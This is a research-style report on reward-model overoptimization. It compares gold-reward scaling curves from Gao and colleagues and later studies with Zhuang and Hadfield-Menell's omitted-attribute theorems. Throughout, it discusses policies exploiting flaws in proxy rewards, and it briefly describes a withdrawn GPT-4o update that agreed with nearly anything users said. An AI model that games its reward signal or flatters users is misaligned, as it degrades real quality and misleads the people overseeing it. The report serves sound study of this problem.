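# Do reward-model overoptimization curves match the predictions of omitted-attribute models?

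## Background: proxy rewards, KL distance and the question

Reward-model overoptimization is the loss of real quality that occurs when developers optimize a language model too strongly for a high score from a reward model, a neural network that scores each response but judges quality imperfectly. At first, the score and the real quality rise together. Later, the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

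Researchers have measured this rise and fall in language models since at least 2020. Other researchers, working more abstractly, model a proxy (anything people optimize in place of what they really want) as an objective that leaves out part of what matters. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing it far enough does harm. The measured and theoretical curves look much the same, but it is less clear that they have the same cause.

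### From comparisons to a reward

A language model samples its response to a prompt, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses, each with its own probability. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy, and training changes it.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can compare two and pick the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) based a training procedure on such judgments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed hired labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and gathered about 64,000 comparisons. To build what is called a reward model, they took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to give a higher number to the summary people had picked.

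The mathematics is older. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on this kind of training, derives it from a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry, in which the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring response has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and if they differ by three, about 95 percent. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. Only score differences enter the formula, so researchers can choose any zero point.

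The result is a rough proxy for human judgment. Preferences have many dimensions, as *Lecture 8* of the same course points out, and a reward model reduces them to one number. It is also trained on a limited number of comparisons, over a fairly narrow range of responses. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues favored length more than people did. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

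### Two ways to optimize against it

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the quantity they maximize is

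r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the initial policy and λ the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was any good.

Best-of-n is a cruder method that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The initial policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squashing the reward scale doesn't change which response is kept.

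Either method can overoptimize the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarizers to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then had labelers compare the results with reference summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, human preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

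Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimized policy does improve on the proxy, even on new prompts. But its proxy score no longer tracks the goal. Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model was agreeing with nearly anything users told it. Its training had used a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline tests had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version.

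Human labels cost too much for anyone to trace such a curve point by point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large, fixed reward model in place of the human. Its score is the gold reward. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its labels. The score from one of these is the proxy reward, which the policy optimizes. Overoptimization here is the stretch in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls, and it begins where gold reward peaks.

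### KL distance

To draw a curve one needs a horizontal axis, some measure of how much optimization has taken place. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one, or KL distance for short:

KL = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

To calculate the KL distance, we divide the probability of each response the optimized policy produces by its probability under the initial policy, take the natural logarithm, and average over responses and prompts. The distance is measured in nats and is 0 before optimization. At 10 nats, a typical response from the optimized policy is about 22,000 times more probable than it was under the initial policy.

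KL is a "distance" only in a loose sense, because swapping the two policies changes its value. For small changes in a policy, KL grows as the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues plot and fit their results against d = √KL, which behaves more like an ordinary length.

For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If every possible response is ranked by proxy reward, each has a value u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the initial policy's probability that lies below it. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL distance of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

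| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Because of the logarithm, the number of samples best-of-n needs grows exponentially with KL distance. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 explainer, reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n takes around 60,000 samples per prompt.

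The derivation of this formula assumes that no single response has much probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this assumption the formula gives only an upper limit. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also proves that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long free-form answers, δ is probably small enough to keep the error small even when n is large, but for one-word answers it is not.

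The same KL distance can also reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods, because a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, and every such change adds KL. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but that PPO had moved further in KL to get there. Onsets in nats are therefore comparable only within a single method.

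### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Lambert traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

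Under either wording, a measure can stop being informative without the goal getting worse. A gold reward that peaks and then falls is a stronger result than a measure becoming uninformative.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the one slogan covers.

- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting basketball players on height alone: height does go with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.
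- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into territory where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may be better answers throughout the training data, and stop being better at lengths the data never reached.
- **Causal.** Someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure and teaches nobody anything.
- **Adversarial.** Another party with different aims exploits the proxy. In the well-known (and possibly invented) story from colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

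The difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart matters most for what follows. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest regressional model, with normally distributed noise, a high proxy value still predicts an above-average goal value, but a lower one than the proxy suggests. The curve therefore rises less than the proxy suggests but does not turn down. A downturn requires a different kind of noise or another mechanism. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in their results mainly to extremal Goodhart and doubt that their models were capable enough for adversarial Goodhart.

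### Omitted attributes, and the question

A proxy can go wrong by leaving something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximizing a proxy does harm, gives the example of a department that wants successful research and measures it by publication count. At first the target does some good, because people finish papers and send them out. But their time is limited, and the count leaves out originality and significance, so working on those takes time away from raising the count. Before long the department publishes many variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

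Originality is an omitted attribute here, meaning a feature of the outcome that people care about but the proxy ignores. Omitting it does harm only when resources are scarce. If staff had unlimited time, they could raise the count without reducing originality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this combination mathematically, with a true utility that depends on many attributes, a proxy that depends on only some of them, and a limit on what resources can achieve. This is the omitted-attribute model whose predictions this report examines.

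A proxy can include every attribute but weight them wrongly, as when a department counts both papers and originality but trades one against the other at a bad rate. Neth notes that the model does not cover such trade-off proxies.

It is much harder to name what a reward model omits than what a publication count omits, because the network takes the whole response as input and nobody chose which attributes it should ignore. Yet Gao and colleagues remark that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples give overoptimization curves very similar to their own. The similarity is suggestive, but almost any process with an early benefit and a growing harm will produce a rise followed by a fall, so a serious comparison has to test more than that shape.

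The question is whether the omitted-attribute model implies the particular shape of the gold-reward curve, where the curve turns, and how both change when the reward model gets bigger or trains on more comparisons.

There are three broad views. Gao and colleagues suggest that the match is real. On their view, under heavy optimization the proxy fails to depend on features that matter, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, and so gold reward falls. A more sceptical view draws on Neth, who accepts that the curves are alike but argues that the central theorem does not establish that true utility will fall in any given case, or how fast, which leaves little for an experiment to confirm or refute. The third view is that no attribute need be missing, because a learned reward contains errors and hard selection favours the largest of them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value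 alignment* (2024) uses a model in which the measure is the goal plus an error, and shows that if extreme errors are common enough, goal and measure become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

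## What the gold-reward experiments measured

All three views concern the same curves. Stiennon and colleagues observed an early version of them with human judges, and in 2022 Gao and colleagues measured them in enough detail to fit formulas to them.

### The design

The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow written instructions. The proxies share its architecture but have only 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two even smaller proxies but dropped them because their scores barely distinguished better answers from worse ones.

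To make the training data, the policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and the gold model scored both. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one, however small the margin. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the team held out 10 percent to check the proxies. Because these labels don't have the noise that inconsistent human labelers introduce, a proxy's mistakes must come from its limited size, its limited data or the way it was trained.

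In the main experiments, the team optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained on human-written answers, against each proxy using both best-of-n and PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs. Afterwards they shifted each reward scale so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to unit variance. A gold reward of 0.5 thus means that answers are, on average, half a standard deviation better than the initial policy's.

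A single pool of N responses per prompt is enough to calculate the whole best-of-n curve up to n = N. If the pool is sorted by proxy reward, lowest first, and n responses are drawn from it at random, best-of-n selects the response at rank i when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all rank below it. This happens with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expected gold reward for each n is the sum of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

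Gold reward rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score at n = 10 to "A sponge," which has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the top answer was a muddled one about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and at n = 30,000 it was one about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

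### The two formulas

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL distance. For reinforcement learning they found

R = d(α − β log d).

They did not derive either formula from a theory. They tried various formulas on the measured curves and kept the ones that worked best.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d* = α/(2β), where the curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β). The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve, α − β − β log d, reaches zero at the d* for which log d* = α/β − 1. At that distance, the bracketed expression α − β log d equals β, so the peak height is βd*.

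| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d* | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of peak | α²/4β | βd* |
| Gold reward back to 0 at | 2d* | about 2.72d* |

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Setting each formula to zero gives the last row. KL distance is the square of d, so a best-of-n policy returns to its initial quality at four times the KL distance of its peak, and a reinforcement-learning policy does so at about 7.4 times. Under both formulas, gold reward then continues to fall without limit.

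The coefficients also mean different things in the two formulas, so comparing α across methods makes little sense. In the parabola, α is the slope at d = 0, while in the logarithmic formula it is the gold reward at d = 1, because log 1 is 0.

The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. A proof by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, makes clear why this is impossible. Suppose that the gold scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the gain in average gold reward, Δ, of any policy at KL distance K. For every positive number t,

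Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd. So gold reward can rise at most in proportion to d, even with a perfect proxy. Real gold scores are only roughly normal, but any distribution without very heavy tails implies a similar limit at small d. The reinforcement-learning formula violates this limit, because R/d = α − β log d grows without bound as d shrinks.

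Gao and colleagues knew about the problem and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at the start, but the formula then extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which has one more coefficient to fit. The best fits had a small γ, where d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, which leads back to the logarithmic formula. With γ = 1, the power law is the best-of-n parabola, so the logarithmic and best-of-n formulas belong to one family and differ in how quickly the loss grows with distance.

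### How well the formulas predict

The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is good evidence for the formula, because predicting new data is much harder than fitting data one has already seen. But the test covers a fairly short stretch of the curve, since using sixty times as many samples increases d by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16.

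The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. The team fitted this formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but predicted results before the data existed only for best-of-n.

Proxy reward was harder to model than gold reward. The best-of-n proxy scores look linear when plotted against d, but they curve slightly, and a linear fit did poorly. The gold-reward formulas, when fitted to proxy scores, underestimated them at larger distances. Under both methods, proxy reward eventually seems to grow roughly in proportion to d, but the team found no formula they trusted. This makes the curves hard to compare with theory, because models of proxy failure usually describe how the true goal changes as the proxy rises, whereas the gold-reward formulas describe how it changes with KL distance.

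If the gold model and its proxies both miss something people care about, gold reward will not fall when answers get worse in that respect. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. In a forum post about the work, first author leogao adds that the experiment does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of choosing a good objective.

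### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared

As in the earlier summarization work, reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n. In these experiments, that is true both for reaching the peak gold reward and for going past it. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy produced by the previous update, so without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly as the square of the number of updates.

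Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Early on, reinforcement learning still needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward.

This suggests that the difference between the two formulas depends more on how each method uses KL distance than on what is wrong with the proxy. If so, a theory of faulty proxies would also need an account of the optimizer to explain why one formula contains d and the other log d.

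### The curve in later experiments

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in training that uses no separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms instead use a reward computed from the policy itself. The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). A policy π is therefore optimal for the reward λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], up to a constant for each prompt. The algorithms adjust the policy until this implied reward agrees with people's recorded preferences.

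The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven values of λ. GPT-4 then judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset. The models' win rate generally rose and then fell as KL distance increased, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms.

The d(α − β log d) formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support using d rather than KL as the axis, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better. Neither formula can hold indefinitely here, since a win rate can't fall below zero.

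Rafailov and colleagues think the decline may have a different cause in direct alignment algorithms than in ordinary reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new kinds of response for the reward model to score, while direct alignment algorithms work from a fixed set of comparisons. If the causes do differ, two mechanisms produce nearly the same curve.

Other researchers have kept the gold-model design and switched to open models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

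Aouad and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, as in the 2022 experiment. In others they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels. For testing they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, enough to take best-of-n to about 8 nats.

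They were mainly interested in how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. For each proxy, they defined the peak as the highest average gold reward at any n they tried. That maximum exists whether the curve falls afterwards, levels off or is still rising at n = 8,192, so their fits are not evidence of a decline. In their summary, they write that performance "can plateau or degrade" beyond a certain KL distance.

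Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a plateau in a near-replication reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three model families, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. Under best-of-n, the gold reward did not rise and then fall up to n = 256. But that is only about 4.5 nats, less than half the range Gao and colleagues covered, so the peak may lie farther out.

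The reinforcement-learning result is harder to explain away. After 600 steps, the policies were between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points, and between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Yet gold reward mostly leveled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. A drop this small needs careful measurement, because the highest of many noisy points tends to overstate the true peak. In simulations with no real decline, using the raw maximum as the peak produced an apparent drop of 0.09 on average. Smoothing the curves first, as Wang and colleagues did, cut this false drop to 0.02.

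They attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which the 2022 experiments mostly lacked. One exploratory run supports this explanation. With a penalty a fifth as strong as the standard one, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with 0.007 or less under stronger-than-standard penalties. The proxies may also have contributed to the plateau. They were only about five to eight times smaller than the gold model, compared with 2,000 times for the smallest proxy in 2022, and probably had fewer serious flaws to exploit.

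A faulty proxy doesn't guarantee that true reward will peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which best-of-n can optimize without systematic harm. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods such as best-of-n that optimize when the model is used. In that analysis, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

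Recent work still finds clear declines. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies using judges that compare two stories and write out a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge, and its verdicts determined an Elo rating, as in chess, for each version of a policy. In one run, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that reasons before deciding, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the final one about 85 percent of the time. This drop was unusually large. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict.

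*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. In a science task, the gold score fell by 22 points. Neither experiment tests the 2022 formulas, because these declines are plotted against training steps, and Raychev and colleagues have only smoothed values for KL and fit no law to them.

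## What the omitted-attribute model assumes and proves

The omitted-attribute model starts from assumptions about resources and incentives and derives what must happen when someone optimizes an incomplete objective for long enough. Gao and colleagues instead measured curves and looked for formulas to fit them.

### Origins in the economics of contracts

A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and economists have long accepted that people can hardly ever write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem when they write a reward function. Designers can't think of every contingency, covering the ones they do think of takes effort, and they don't know how to express some of what they want as a reward. They also sometimes leave gaps on purpose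 because they expect to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns reward only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because only the reward guides its behavior. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out.

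*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay rises in proportion to the measured results, and the burden of working depends only on total effort, so paying more for one task draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The model partly supports the critics, because the best contract can be a fixed wage even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

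Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how strong an incentive should be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead take an incomplete objective as given and ask what happens when a machine pursues it without limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already answered this informally in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observed that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, which can be very bad if people care about one of those.

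### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. The true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the rest stay the same.

Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing at once. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i.

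The proxy, Ũ, is a continuous and strictly increasing function of J attributes, where J is less than L, and it contains no measurement error. Neth points out that the model includes no uncertainty. The state at any moment is a single point, whereas a language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses.

The optimizer, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the robot, starts at an initial state and moves continuously through feasible ones. In the long run, it must bring the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, or raise it without limit if there is no highest value. They treat the robot as a black box, assuming nothing else about its route, so the theorems hold for any algorithm that optimizes the proxy fully. However, "time" in the model only puts states in order, so the same theorems apply to a robot that follows the same route at twice the speed.

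### Where full optimization ends

By Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an omitted attribute k ended above its lower bound. Lowering k slightly would reduce C, because C is strictly increasing. The robot could then slightly increase some attribute j that the proxy includes and still be in a feasible state. This would raise the proxy value, because the proxy ignores k and increases with j. So the original state did not maximize the proxy, and the robot's path could not have ended there.

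Russell's remark was about extreme values in general. In this model, the shared budget makes the extreme a low one, because the robot can free resources for the proxy only by lowering an omitted attribute.

This proof doesn't use true utility, so Theorem 1 alone can't show that optimization does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the end state "may not even be suboptimal." Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Moving one unit from x to y raises true utility by one, so full optimization of the proxy, which drives x to its lower bound, also maximizes true utility.

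Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy is the robot's only objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems without that assumption. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, giving weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the designer's true objective. The result is milder than Theorem 1's: the agent puts less effort than it should into dimensions that the evaluation misses, but it may still put in some.

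Suppose that two dimensions matter equally, that quality grows as the square root of effort, and that the evaluation covers only one dimension but gives it the correct weight. The ideal is an even split of effort. At λ = 0.5 the unmeasured dimension gets 20 percent of the effort, and at λ = 0.9 it gets about 1 percent. As λ approaches 1, its share falls to zero, as in Theorem 1. Quality never rises as λ increases, because the split at λ = 0 is already ideal. Producing the early gains seen in the gold-reward experiments therefore requires both an omitted attribute and a starting point that leaves room for improvement.

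### When the end state is bad

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which full optimization must do harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. In this setting, a set is compact if it contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or ends up with true utility below u.

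If the condition holds, then for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, full optimization eventually brings true utility down to u or lower if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. The theorem also states that if the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The condition is enough because, for a given utility level u, the proxy can exceed its highest value among states with utility of at least u. That set of states is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy value. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from there frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which takes the proxy above that value. A robot that gets close enough to the proxy's maximum must therefore be in a state with utility below u. The lower bound matters because the argument requires that the omitted attribute can still be lowered.

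Neth's other two-attribute example meets all the conditions. The attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If beauty can't go below 0, fully optimizing the proxy leaves both happiness and utility at about 4.25. If the lower bound on beauty is −100 instead, happiness ends only slightly higher, at about 4.32, but utility falls to −95.68.

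This also clarifies what "arbitrarily low" means in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's summary of the theorem. In a world with fixed lower bounds, as in this example, utility stops falling at some finite level. The theorem concerns a whole family of worlds, and it guarantees that utility can end below any chosen level if the lower bound is low enough. (Neth objects to the compactness condition itself, partly because it excludes every utility function that has a limit on how bad things can get.)

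Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test based on what they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

the true utility gained by raising the attribute slightly, per unit of resource spent on it. Proposition 1 lists three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and tends to zero.
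- Both U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

The first condition is the important one, and it amounts to diminishing returns. As the robot keeps moving resources from one attribute to another, each unit it adds to the growing attribute raises utility by less, eventually by almost nothing, while each unit it takes from the shrinking attribute lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. Even if the exchange raises total utility at first, it must eventually lower it, and the losses then grow without limit.

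In the example where optimization did no harm, the sensitivities were always 1 for x and 2 for y, so the exchange never got worse. The happiness-and-beauty example is compact but fails the third condition, because each further reduction in beauty frees less of the resource. Proposition 1 is therefore a sufficient but not necessary test.

### What guarantees an initial rise

Nothing so far implies that true utility rises before it falls. Proposition 3 shows that a black-box robot can lower it from the start. For example, the robot could raise a proxy attribute at a tiny rate ε while lowering an omitted attribute at the huge rate 1/ε. The proxy rises, as required, but for small enough ε true utility drops immediately. If people can switch the robot off but can't predict its route, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off at once, for a gain of zero.

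The robot in this example destroys far more than it needs to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, describes this as not lowering omitted attributes without purpose. Formally, an efficient robot may move to a state only if no other feasible state gives at least as high a proxy value while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. The robot can still sacrifice omitted attributes, but everything it frees by doing so must go to the attributes in the proxy.

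Theorem 3 guarantees that true utility rises at first if the proxy also meets two conditions. The proxy must contain the J attributes with the highest sensitivities at the start, and it must equal true utility with the omitted attributes frozen at their starting values. Then, in some region around the starting state, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

The argument again depends on exchange rates. At the start, a unit of resource is worth more in any attribute in the proxy than in any omitted attribute. An efficient robot moves resources only from omitted attributes to those in the proxy, so every small exchange is a gain. The sensitivities change as the robot moves, but close to the start the change is too small to cancel the gain. The theorem doesn't give the size of this region, so it doesn't predict where the peak is.

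These assumptions are demanding because the designer has to know which attributes matter most at the margin and weight them correctly against one another. The paper's remedies, such as updating the proxy as optimization proceeds, depend on similar knowledge. In the gold-reward experiments, by contrast, the researchers observed the early rise without having to choose attributes to produce it.

### The recommender example

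Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the sum of the squared attributes cannot exceed 100.

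Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is harder still. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and community well-being. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, as it might if it ranked content at random or by date.

If the robot uses all the available resources, keeps A equal to B and keeps C equal to D, the curve has a simple formula. Let P be the proxy value, A + B, and let Q be C + D. The four squares then add up to (P² + Q²)/2. Setting this equal to 100 gives Q = √(200 − P²), so true utility is

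U = P + √(200 − P²).

| Proxy value P | A and B, each | C and D, each | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 14.14 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

The slope of the curve is 1 − P/√(200 − P²). It is positive until P = 10, where U peaks at 20. After that, the curve falls more and more steeply. Almost a third of U's total fall comes in the last one percent of the proxy's rise, between P = 14 and P = 14.14.

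Sensitivity explains the turning point. One more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility and uses 2s_i of the resource, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s_i). In the first row of the table, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality, but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The proxy contains the two most sensitive attributes, as Theorem 3 requires, and utility rises. At the peak, all four sensitivities are 0.1. Past the peak, each unit of resource would add more utility if it went to the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

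The same starting state can produce different curves. If the designers had put diversity and well-being in the proxy instead, utility would have fallen from the start, from 16 to 14.14. With the original proxy, an inefficient robot could first cut diversity and well-being to zero, lowering utility to 2, and only then raise the other two attributes. Utility would then rise to 14.14 as the robot reached the same end state as in the table.

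### Does the example meet the theorem's conditions?

Strictly, this example doesn't satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in the caption to their plot that it "meets the conditions of Theorem 2." The theorem requires a cost that increases with every attribute over its whole range. The example's cost uses squares, which get larger as a negative number falls, so lowering an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them.

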